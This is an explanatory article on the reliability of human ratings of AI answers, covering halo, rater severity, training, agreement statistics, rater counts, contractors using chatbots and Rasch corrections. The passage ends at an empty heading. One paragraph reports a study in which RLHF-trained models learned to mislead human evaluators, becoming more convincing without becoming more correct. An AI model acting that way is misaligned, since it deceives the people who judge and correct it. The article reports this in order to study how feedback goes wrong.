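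The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the problem in 1920, using ratings of military officers and cadets. He thought that raters couldn't judge the different aspects of a person separately. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.64 with those for character and 0.51 with those for physique. When eight judges rated the same men, the ratings for general ability as an officer correlated on average at 0.67 with those for flying ability, which is a much more specialised skill.

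Researchers still look for halo by checking whether ratings of different qualities rise and fall together. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) recruited 124 crowd workers to rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommended films to another. The workers scored 18 qualities from 1 to 5. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to buy were so closely related that they seemed to reflect one overall judgement. Ratings of accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and three other qualities were also closely related to one another. Ratings of humanness and rapport were less closely related to the others, but the workers agreed less about them.

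Müller and colleagues interpret this as a strong halo effect, but the qualities may really go together. Someone who gets a good film recommendation has reason to be satisfied with it and to trust the recommender. Psychologists call a real connection between qualities "true halo" and one that exists only in the rater's mind "illusory halo". A correlation between ratings combines the two. Because of this problem, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a review, called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research.

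An experiment can separate the two kinds of halo by changing one quality of an answer while keeping another the same. A developer could make a second copy of answer D without "Happy travels!" and the reminder about the passport, then show each copy to a different group of raters. Both copies give the same wrong departure time. If the friendlier copy gets higher ratings for correctness, its friendliness must have affected those ratings.

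In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowd workers a request with two answers from the same model, one of which the model had written for a different request. The misplaced answer deserved a low mark for relevance, but its factual accuracy didn't depend on the request, and the workers had been told to judge facts in absolute terms. They still marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong and as self-contradictory more often than the others.

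Raters did not penalize the misplaced answers in this way for repetition or formatting. Those faults are easy to see, while a factual error may take several searches to confirm. The halo effect may therefore be strongest for qualities that take the most work to check.

Saal and colleagues describe a similar distinction from the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In the weaker form of halo, the rater uses an overall impression in place of missing information, as when someone who knows no medicine trusts a well-written medical answer. In the stronger form, the impression changes a judgement the rater had enough information to make independently. Answer D could produce the stronger form, because the request contains everything a rater needs to work out the right time.

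The order of the questions also affects how closely the overall rating reflects individual qualities. In Hosking and colleagues' study, one group checked for a list of errors before giving an overall score, and another gave only the overall score. The first group's scores followed those errors more closely. A developer who wants mistakes to count in the overall rating may therefore want to ask about them first.

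### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues' best-known experiment tested whether confident wording hides mistakes. It used models available in 2023, such as Llama 2, so its error rates are out of date. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions, including one to sound authoritative and persuasive and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

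| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to the crowd workers | According to the researchers | Workers' rate divided by researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only 300 examples for each type of error, about 60 for each of the four hidden instructions and the baseline without one, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% may be chance. They also knew what the experiment was about. Still, the gap between their findings and the workers' is large in all three rows and widest for the assertive answers.

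The workers were paid £0.60 to check a pair of answers for every type of error. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes on each pair. Better-paid raters might have caught more errors.

Separate groups of workers rated the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, each from 1 to 5, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.68. Good answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertive wording raised the scores. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal of a reasonable request deserves a low score. In another part of the study, refusals lowered the overall score more than any other fault did, and much more than factual errors did.

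Raters' mistakes can grow when a model is trained to win their approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models this way and measured how often people misjudged their output. After training, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. The models had become more convincing but not more correct. A model trained to be correct misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be training on flawed judgements of quality.

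People's expectations also affect their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. The experiment varied how the models were presented to users, while separate raters scored the resulting work without knowing the model or its presentation. Developers can hide a model's name from contractors, but not from ordinary users rating a product they chose themselves.

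In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted between answers from different AI models. Adjusting the results for style shrank the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated of ten models from 365 points to 208. Style may explain much of the original gap, but the adjustment may also have removed some real differences in quality. The three lowest-rated models often gave short answers, which may have lacked something the user needed.

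### How much of a rating comes from the rater

In the table of three raters, differences between the raters' means account for 46% of the variation in the 18 ratings. Differences between the answers account for 44%, and the remaining 10% comes from neither. A single rating from the table therefore reflects the rater about as much as the answer.

Workplace ratings can reflect the rater more than the person being rated. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, analysed two datasets, one of 2,350 managers and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. Individual raters' tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in the first dataset and 53% in the second. The managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%, and random error for 11% and 18%.

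The 62% includes halo and personal liking as well as leniency and severity, because it covers anything that moved one person's ratings of a manager up or down together without moving other people's. Jackson and colleagues separated some of these causes in ratings of 392 managers at a British manufacturer. Supervisors' general leniency or severity accounted for 17–22% of the variation, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. Supervisors' particular opinions of particular managers accounted for another 26–34%. How a manager did on one quality compared with the others accounted for about 1% at most.

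Jackson and colleagues argue that some of the opinions particular to one rater may reflect knowledge the other raters lack. For example, one supervisor may see a manager with clients, while another sees the same manager organising deliveries. This argument is weaker for AI answers because every rater reads the same text. But a rater with medical training may still notice a dangerous omission that the others miss, and her unusually low rating would then be the most accurate.

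Comparable percentages for AI answers are harder to find. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings that OpenAI collected for a 2020 study of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe, and one of the severe raters, rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. Severe raters, including rater 10, had scored one of the best models, and it moved up the ranking after a statistical correction for their severity.

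In Müller and colleagues' data, differences between the conversations accounted for 12% of the variation in single ratings of humanness and 30% in those of accuracy. The rest was rater habits and noise. A simpler calculation put the share due to conversations at zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, which Müller and colleagues attribute to strict and lenient raters. This is doubtful because both calculations count differences in strictness as error and should have given similar results. A fault in fitting the simpler model seems more likely.

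Training can make severity differences very small. In one set of student essays analysed in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two trained human raters differed in severity by about 1% of the score range, which would be 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 6. The model judges differed by 15–33%. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that exam companies use large pools of highly trained raters, many of whom do the work for years, while AI companies often hire people for temporary projects. Contractors who rate AI answers probably differ in severity more than those essay raters but less than Scullen and colleagues' managers.

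### High ratings and good answers

Leniency, central tendency and halo all leave patterns in the ratings, but good answers can leave the same patterns. The mean may be high because the answers were good, and the spread may be narrow because they were about equally good. If the six answers in the table were all ordinary, C would be the accurate rater, and A and B would be recording differences that didn't exist. Someone who sees only C's row can't rule this out.

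Most of the fifteen raters of the news summaries gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that this might reflect the true quality of the summaries or the raters' failure to distinguish between points on the scale. For coherence, a 7 meant that the summary was "perfectly clear", and a short news summary from a decent model may well deserve that. This ambiguity will come up more often as models improve and more ratings fall at the top of the scale.

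Different measures of the same error can also give opposite results. Saal and colleagues describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of scale. The researchers compared the scales using 16 statistical measures of leniency, central tendency, halo and agreement. One scale did better on nine measures and the other on five, and two showed no difference. Even for leniency alone, one scale did better on the average rating and the other on how skewed the ratings were.

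The best remedy is a fully crossed design, in which every rater scores every answer. We can then think of each rating as a sum:

rating = quality of the answer + rater's leniency or severity + everything else

All the raters in the table scored the same six answers, so answer quality can't explain why A's mean is 2.0 points higher than B's. If A and B had scored different answers, answer quality could have explained the whole difference.

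A crossed design also helps detect central tendency. Raters A and B, who presumably worked separately, both rated answers 3 and 5 well above answers 4 and 6. This agreement would be unlikely if the answers were all equally good, so C's similar scores probably understate a real difference.

If 15 raters each score the same 1,000 answers, they have to make 15,000 ratings, compared with 1,000 if each answer is scored once. Fewer ratings are needed if raters get separate batches that all include the same few calibration answers. Suppose two raters each average 5.0 on the rest of their batches, and the whole panel averages 3.8 on the calibration answers. If one of the two averages 4.8 on the calibration answers, she is about a point more generous than the panel. If the other averages 3.8, his batch probably did contain better answers.

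The calibration answers should range from very poor to excellent, because middling answers alone can't show whether a rater avoids the ends of the scale. They should also appear throughout the project. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of raters, points out that raters' behaviour may change as they work.

Neither method can detect a bias that all the raters share. Suppose answers 3 and 5 got the highest ratings because they sounded confident, and both were wrong. All three rows would look no different, and the sum above would count the effect of the confident wording as quality. Shared leniency is just as hard to see, because if A, B and C all gave one point more than the descriptions allow, the differences between them wouldn't change.

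*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that raters can agree on a biased assessment, so high agreement doesn't rule out bias. Saal and colleagues cite a 1975 study by Borman in which training raters to avoid halo seems to have made their ratings more accurate but lowered their agreement. The raters may have agreed more before the training partly because they shared first impressions.

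Finding a bias that raters share requires evidence from outside the ratings. A developer can have experts check the facts or compare ratings of two versions of an answer that differ only in wording. Hosking and colleagues had to check the facts themselves to find out how many errors the crowd had missed.

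## Training raters and measuring their agreement

Experts can help before the rating starts as well as afterwards. If they agree on ratings for a few dozen sample answers, new raters can practise on those answers and see where their own numbers differ. Psychologists call this frame-of-reference training. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 for people who rate employees. For the flight question it might go like this:

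1. The trainer explains what the scale measures and goes through the six anchor descriptions, with an example for each point.
2. The trainees rate answers A to D on their own.
3. The trainer shows them the experts' ratings, which are 2, 4, 5 and 1.
4. The group discusses the differences. A trainee who gave answer D a 3 says she liked its tone and clear working, and the trainer shows her that the subtraction is wrong, so the cap applies.

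The group then repeats steps 2 to 4 with new answers. *Teaching raters to see*, an article on assessing health professionals, lists comparisons of neighbouring performance levels among the usual training exercises. The trainer could show raters an answer rated 3 and one rated 4 for the same prompt, since they probably won't need much help telling a 1 from a 6.

The experts' ratings are only what some experienced people agreed on. If they all overlook an error, raters trained on their ratings will learn to overlook it too.

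### What training improves

Woehr and Huffcutt's (1994) *Rater training for performance appraisal* reviewed four kinds of training. Rater error training warns people about halo, leniency and similar errors. Performance dimension training explains the qualities being rated, and behavioural observation training teaches people to watch closely and take notes. Frame-of-reference training, which adds practice and comparison with experts' ratings, improved accuracy the most, where accuracy means closeness to those ratings.

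*Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) gives the size of that effect as *d* = 0.83. This means the average trained rater was 0.83 standard deviations better than the average untrained one, and ahead of about 80% of untrained raters. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and found an effect of 0.50, which puts the average trained rater ahead of about 69%. The larger review's estimate is probably more reliable.

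Accuracy improved more on some measures than on others. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains in Borman's differential accuracy, which uses the correlation between a rater's scores and the experts'. A rater could therefore do very well on this measure and still give scores that are consistently two points too high.

Some of the benefit of training may come from practice alone. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) tested the parts of frame-of-reference training against a stricter control group than earlier studies had used. Practice ratings and feedback made raters more accurate. Explanations of the qualities and standards made raters agree more with each other but did not bring their ratings closer to the experts' ratings. In an experiment by Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, people got better at noticing what happened in a film each time they took the test, whichever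 training they had received.

Warning raters about errors seems to improve accuracy the least. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither, and had them rate videotaped performances. Accuracy training raised accuracy and reduced leniency. Error training reduced halo but changed neither leniency nor accuracy. A rater warned about halo can avoid the appearance of it by giving an answer different numbers for tone and correctness, whether or not the answer deserves them.

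Results from medicine are more discouraging. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, reviewed 14 studies of training doctors to assess trainees, and ten found that the training had no effect. In one, surgeons who had watched a video about rating errors had a reliability of 0.71, against 0.80 for those who hadn't. Many of the studies were small enough to miss a real benefit. The only study that Vergis and colleagues judged to be high quality found an improvement in agreement that lasted eight months, but the training was a four-day workshop.

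Giving raters practice with feedback takes less time for a developer than for a hospital, because a rater can read and score twenty practice answers in an hour, while hospital raters have to watch a trainee operate, which takes a long time.

### Calibration answers and hidden checks

After training, a developer can also use some of the expert-rated sample answers as an entrance test and hide others among the ordinary work as calibration answers.

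In *HELM Instruct*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2024) had two groups of crowd workers rate answers from four AI models on five qualities, from 1 to 5. They recruited the first group on Mechanical Turk, starting with 19 workers who had done well on an earlier project and keeping 16 who passed a test on 17 answers that the researchers had rated themselves. They then monitored these workers and sent them personal feedback. The data company Scale AI supplied the second group, who took the same test and also had to stay accurate on hidden test cases throughout the project.

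To pass the entrance test, Mechanical Turk workers had to be within one point of the researchers' rating more than 85% of the time. That is lenient on a five-point scale, because someone who always gives a 4 is within one point on every answer the researchers rated 3, 4 or 5. An entrance test therefore needs plenty of bad answers to screen out such raters.

Hidden calibration answers can also reveal drift, a gradual change in how a rater uses the scale. Suppose a rater scores 20 of them each month, and her rating of the same answer typically varies by half a point between readings. Her monthly average could then move by about 0.3 by chance, so a bigger change suggests that she has become stricter or more generous. If all the raters' averages move in the same direction, the developer should look for a shared cause, such as a new version of the guide.

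Using the same 20 answers every month won't work for long, because raters will start to recognise them. Once a rater knows which answers are checks, her ratings of them are weak evidence of how she rates other answers.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers to which two raters give the same number. It can be high by chance. If two raters each give a 5 to a random 90% of answers and a 4 to the rest, without reading them, they will match 82% of the time.

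Cohen's kappa allows for matches that happen by chance, and its weighted version also counts large disagreements as worse than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average disagreement observed) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

A two-point difference counts twice as much as a one-point difference with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. The researcher finds the disagreement expected by chance by pairing every rating from one rater with every rating from the other, even when the ratings are for different answers.

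In the earlier table of three raters, A gave the six answers 5, 5, 6, 4, 6 and 4, and B gave them 3, 3, 4, 2, 5 and 1. Their ratings differ by 2.0 points on average, and they would differ by 2.11 on average by chance, so the linear weighted kappa is 1 − 2.0/2.11 = 0.05. But the correlation between their ratings is 0.95. If A had rated every answer two points lower, the two would have matched on four of the six.

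Kappa compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. Alpha also divides observed disagreement by expected disagreement and subtracts the result from 1. To find the expected disagreement, the researcher pools everybody's ratings and compares all possible pairs. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings, depending on whether the scale is ordinal or interval. With squared differences, A, B and C have an observed disagreement of 2.67 and an expected disagreement of 3.35, so alpha is 1 − 2.67/3.35 = 0.20.

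The intraclass correlation (ICC) asks how much of the variation in the ratings comes from the answers. For a single rating, the absolute-agreement form is

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

where each V is a variance. If *k* raters have all scored the same *n* answers, the calculation starts with three quantities:

- M(answers) is *k* times the variance of the answers' average ratings.
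- M(raters) is *n* times the variance of the raters' averages.
- M(rest) measures what remains. For each rating, subtract the answer's average and the rater's average and add the overall average. Then square the results, add them up and divide by (*n* − 1)(*k* − 1).

From these, V(rest) = M(rest), V(answers) = [M(answers) − M(rest)]/*k* and V(raters) = [M(raters) − M(rest)]/*n*. For A, B and C, M(answers) is 2.5, M(raters) is 6.5 and M(rest) is 0.3. The variances are therefore 0.73 for answers, 1.03 for raters and 0.30 for the rest, and the ICC is 0.73/2.07 = 0.35. Another form, the consistency ICC, leaves out V(raters) and gives 0.71.

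| Measure | Raters | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A and B | 0.95 |
| Exact agreement | A and B | 0 of 6 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | A and B | 0.05 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | A and B | 0.32 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | All three | 0.20 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | All three | 0.35 |
| ICC, consistency | All three | 0.71 |

A report could truthfully describe these raters as agreeing almost perfectly or hardly at all, depending on which form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) it uses. The consistency form is appropriate if every rater scores every answer and only the order of the answers matters. If each answer goes to whichever rater is free, differences in how harshly raters score also matter, so the absolute-agreement form is appropriate.

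The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Without answers 5 and 6, which have the highest and lowest averages, the absolute-agreement ICC falls from 0.35 to 0.28, although A's scores are still just as far above B's and C's on average. ICCs from two projects are comparable only if their answers vary in quality by about the same amount.

### Agreement by private rules

A group can also raise its agreement by inventing rules. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had six pairs of researchers rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Every pair got the same one-sentence definition of each quality. Partners rated 50 replies separately, met for half an hour to discuss their disagreements, and then rated again. The target was an average linear weighted kappa of 0.7.

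Two of the pairs re-rated the same 50 replies, in a new order, until they reached the target, and then moved on to new replies, where their agreement dropped. The other four pairs got new replies every time, and none of them reached 0.7. The first two pairs may therefore have agreed partly because they remembered what they had decided about particular replies.

The pairs settled on different rules. For information content, one successful pair judged replies by how specific they were, and the other by their length and correctness. Among the remaining pairs, two gave any relevant reply at least a 3, even one that added nothing new, and two gave such replies a low score. Lee and colleagues compare these rules to common law, which judges build up from precedents and which differs between countries.

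Each pair then wrote a guide, and workers on Mechanical Turk used it to rate 400 replies. Only workers who had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers on a trial task could take part. This table shows how well the workers agreed with each other.

| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both using pair 1's guide | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
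| Both using pair 2's guide | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One using each of those guides | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Pairs 3 to 6, same guide (average) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Pairs 3 to 6, different guides (average) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Raters usually agreed more when they used the same guide, but agreement was far below 0.7 even among workers who shared a guide and had passed a test. The guide evidently left out much of what the researchers had agreed on. Changing the guide reduced agreement least for appropriateness, perhaps because most people already have a similar idea of what makes a sensible reply.

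*HELM Instruct* is an easier version of the same test, since both of its crowds used the same questions and the same worded choices from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues correlated the ratings of the two crowds and two model judges. The six pairwise correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, so the two crowds correlated at no more than 0.72 on individual answers. A developer who changes suppliers partway through a project could see some ratings change even if the guide stays the same.

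Experts can disagree for reasons that no rating guide will resolve. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used a shared, calibrated rubric to score eight aspects of each of 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and for one aspect Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, meaning that the psychiatrists disagreed more than chance would predict. Some were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

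In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent account of what a good answer should do. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person talking, and the third stressed the person's culture. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. *HelpSteer2* dropped samples when raters' scores were more than 2 points apart, a rule that would probably remove many of those answers. Agreement among the remaining ratings would be higher, but an assistant trained on them would learn less about conversations where a mistake can be fatal.

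### How many raters each answer needs

Averaging several people's ratings makes the result more reliable. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* ratings as

*k*ρ / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively AI models draw, uses this to decide how many people should rate each drawing. Reaching its target reliability of 0.75 takes 3(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, rounded up, where ρ is the reliability of a single rating. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, ρ was 0.39 for creativity, so five raters would be enough. Differences in raters' severity count as error in the 0.39 figure, which is right when different drawings go to different raters.

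| Reliability of one rating | Average of 2 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1 |

Adding a second rater usually improves reliability more than adding any later one. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) found the same for essay marks. Li and colleagues' experiment with MT-Bench answers implies a single-rater reliability of 0.43, which would require about four raters.

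A developer who doesn't know ρ can estimate it from a pilot, as *PainterBench* does with 30 drawings. An estimate from so few drawings is rough, so it is safer to plan for a reliability below the estimate.

The formula treats disagreement as random error around a correct rating. If the psychiatrists' ICCs describe single ratings, reaching an ICC of 0.75 would take 8 to 32 psychiatrists per answer, depending on the aspect. Their average would be stable, but an average of 3 could mean that half of them found the answer dangerous and half found it good.

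More raters per answer also means fewer answers for the same money. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 ratings of one assistant, wants its average score and has a large pool of raters. With *N* answers and *K* different raters for each, the squared standard error of the average is

V(answers)/*N* + [V(raters) + V(rest)]/(*NK*)

For a fixed number of ratings, rating more answers gives a more precise average score than using more raters per answer. With the variances from the three-rater table, the standard error is 0.05 points for 1,000 answers rated once each and 0.09 points for 100 answers rated ten times each.

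Other uses of the ratings need more raters per answer. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item were too few to show reliably that one model beats another. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget between items and raters. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, they concluded that each item needs at least ten raters rather than the usual three to five. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are divided well. Measures that use only the majority's verdict need many items and few raters, while measures of how raters' opinions vary on each item need more raters.

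A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), also accounted for differences between individual raters. This made differences between models look less significant, and confirming them took a larger budget. The researchers could test this on only a few datasets, because public ones often leave out which rater gave which rating. A developer can avoid that problem with very little effort by keeping an anonymous number for each rater.

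### Raters who use AI

These calculations assume that each rating is a separate person's judgement. The contractors who lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using AI broke that assumption. In Cox's September 2026 article about them, one contractor said that colleagues use AI "all the time". Another, who lost the job for it, said they wanted "a little boost" with work that brought no joy.

Raters who secretly use the same chatbot make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two raters give the same number 90% of the time when both use the chatbot and 40% of the time otherwise. If half of the raters use it, a quarter of all pairs consist of two users, and overall agreement rises from 40% to 52.5%. A manager would mistake this for better training. The Spearman–Brown formula would also overstate the value of extra raters, because five people who consult the same chatbot provide little more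 information than one person would.

Careless raters lower agreement. Cox spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose between answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. On a scale from 1 to 6, someone who rates at random matches any colleague only one time in six, which makes them easy to spot. Someone who reliably prefers the worst answer is even easier to spot, because their ratings correlate negatively with everyone else's.

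Raters who use chatbots to do their work are harder to catch. According to an internal document that Cox quotes, the people who check contractors' work should look for an overall pattern, including repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, rather than rely on AI detection tools. If raters give only a number, with no written critique, speed is the only one of these signs left to check. Hidden calibration answers won't help if a chatbot would rate them as the experts did, so the set should include some that popular chatbots rate wrongly, such as a persuasive answer with an error that only a careful reader would find.

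## Correcting for strict and lenient raters

Training narrows the differences between raters but rarely removes them, so a developer may also correct the ratings afterwards. The simplest correction is to calculate how far each rater's average score is above or below the panel's average and subtract that difference from each of the rater's scores.

Suppose model X wrote answers 1 to 3 in the table of three raters, and model Y wrote answers 4 to 6. If only A rates X and only B rates Y, X looks far better than Y because A is lenient and B is strict. The 18 ratings in the table average 3.83, and A's mean is 1.17 above that while B's is 0.83 below it. Subtracting 1.17 from A's ratings and adding 0.83 to B's removes most of the gap between the models.

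| Ratings used | Average for X | Average for Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's for X and B's for Y | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| The same ratings, minus each rater's offset | 4.17 | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| All 18 ratings | 4.11 | 3.56 | 0.56 |

The corrected gap is still a little larger than the gap in the full table, because C saw only half as big a difference between the models as A and B did, and C's ratings of the answers count only in the last row.

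The offsets have to come from answers that both raters scored, such as calibration answers. If the developer worked them out from only A's ratings of X and B's ratings of Y, both models would end up with the same average, however different they really were.

Offsets based on a few answers are rough. The variance left over in the table, after allowing for answers and raters, is 0.30. If two raters score the same *n* answers, the difference between their averages therefore has a standard error of √(2 × 0.30/*n*), which is 0.32 points for 6 answers, 0.17 for 20 and 0.10 for 60. When raters hardly differ in severity, subtracting a rough offset can add more error than it removes. A developer can allow for this by subtracting only part of it:

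share to subtract = V(raters) / [V(raters) + V(rest)/*n*]

With six calibration answers, the share is 95% for A, B and C, whose severity varies a lot, but only 50% for well-trained raters with a V(raters) of 0.05.

### Standardising each rater's scores

Subtracting an offset doesn't change C's habit of using only 3s and 4s. Standardising corrects for the spread of a rater's scores as well as their average:

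*z* = (rating − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

A one-point difference becomes 1.1 for A, 0.7 for B and 1.8 for C. The larger figure for C is fair if C avoids the ends of the scale and has to be quite impressed to go from a 3 to a 4.

Converting ratings to z-scores does harm if C's ratings vary mostly by chance. A and B each gave answers 1 and 2 the same rating, but C gave them a 4 and a 3. In the raw averages, the difference between these two answers is 14% of the difference between the best and worst answers. In the z-score averages it is 27%, so C's opinion counts for nearly twice as much.

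An answer's z-score also depends on the other answers in the rater's batch. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, gives an example with scores out of 100. A translation that gets 50 has a z-score of 0 if the rater's other three scores are 25, 50 and 75. Its z-score is 0.39 if the others are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. WMT, an annual machine translation competition, ranks systems by z-scores. Some workers' batches include human translations or deliberately spoiled ones, so a system can get a lower z-score because its output appeared in the same batch as a good human translation. In Knowles's simulations, unusually good or bad systems could change the ranking.

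Standardised scores also no longer correspond to the anchor descriptions. For *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions and answers about English, raters scored five answers to each question, three from AI systems and two from people, on a scale from 1 to 5. A source's average z-score shows whether raters scored its answers above or below the others they saw, but not whether any of the answers were good.

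Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested how much standardising helps. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations, and a formula turned the errors into scores. Three people rated every translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller evaluations from nearly 140,000 ratings. They checked how often a second evaluation agreed with every significant difference found in the first.

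Z-scores generally gave more repeatable rankings than raw scores or two other corrections, though Riley and colleagues warn that a repeatable ranking can still be wrong. The gain was often modest when the same rater had scored every system's translation of a document. It was larger when the simulation assigned translations to raters without regard to system or gave a few raters most of the work. For one of the two language pairs, sending all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled the chance of a repeatable ranking. A developer who sends every assistant's answer to a prompt to the same rater gets much of this benefit without any correction, because the rater's leniency raises all the assistants' scores.

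Random assignment can partly make up for a lack of shared answers. With the variances from the three-rater table, having two raters each score about 69 randomly chosen answers measures their difference in severity as precisely as having both score the same 20. Random batches have similar average quality, so standardising each rater's scores removes little real difference in quality. Standardising is much riskier if one rater got all the medical questions and the other all the requests for jokes.

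### The many-facet Rasch model

Subtracting a fixed offset can give a rating outside the scale. B's offset is −0.83, so if B gives a 6, the corrected rating is 6.83. Lenient and strict raters also can't differ much on an excellent answer, because the lenient one can't rate it above 6.

The many-facet Rasch model avoids both problems by predicting how likely each point on the scale is. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch designed the original model for tests, with one term for the person and one for the question. In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended it to ratings by adding a term for the rater. It can be written as

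log(P*ₖ* / P*ₖ*₋₁) = answer quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold *k*

- **P*ₖ* / P*ₖ*₋₁** is the probability that the rater gives *k* divided by the probability that she gives the point below it. If a 5 is twice as likely as a 4, this is 2.
- **Answer quality** is what the developer wants to know. The higher it is, the more likely the higher of the two points.
- **Item difficulty** is how hard it is to score well on the quality being rated. Correctness may be harder than fluency.
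- **Rater severity** is higher for stricter raters.
- **Threshold *k*** is how hard it is to get from point *k* − 1 to point *k*. A scale from 1 to 6 has five thresholds.

All of these are in the same units, called logits. This table shows the model's predictions for an answer of quality 1, with an item difficulty of 0 and thresholds of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

| Rater's severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average rating |
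|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 15% | 41% | 41% | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 13% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 4.5 |
| 1 (severe) | 2% | 13% | 35% | 35% | 13% | 2% | 3.5 |

The lenient and severe raters differ by 1.7 points on this answer. On an answer of quality 3, they would average 5.9 and 5.2, a difference of only about 0.7.

The developer starts with only the ratings, and software finds the qualities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that make those ratings most probable. This works only if raters score some of the same answers. Suppose raters A and B have no answers in common. Raising A's severity by 1 and the quality of every answer A rated by 1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. If A's ratings are lower than B's, the developer therefore can't tell whether A is stricter or rated worse answers.

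Raters A and B can be compared even if they rated none of the same answers, as long as a third rater rated some of each one's answers, but the errors from the two comparisons add up. If the third rater has 20 answers in common with each of them, the standard error of the difference between A and B is about 0.24 points on the rating scale, compared with 0.17 if A and B both rated the same 20 answers.

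In the simplest version of the model, all raters have the same thresholds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used this version for ratings of summaries, fitting it once to people's ratings and once to model judges'. This version corrects for severity but not for central tendency. Correcting for central tendency requires separate thresholds for each rater, because a rater who avoids the ends of the scale has thresholds that are farther apart. If the thresholds in the example were twice as far apart, a rater of severity 0 would give the answer a 4 in 56% of cases and a 6 in 1%.

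### Points that raters skip

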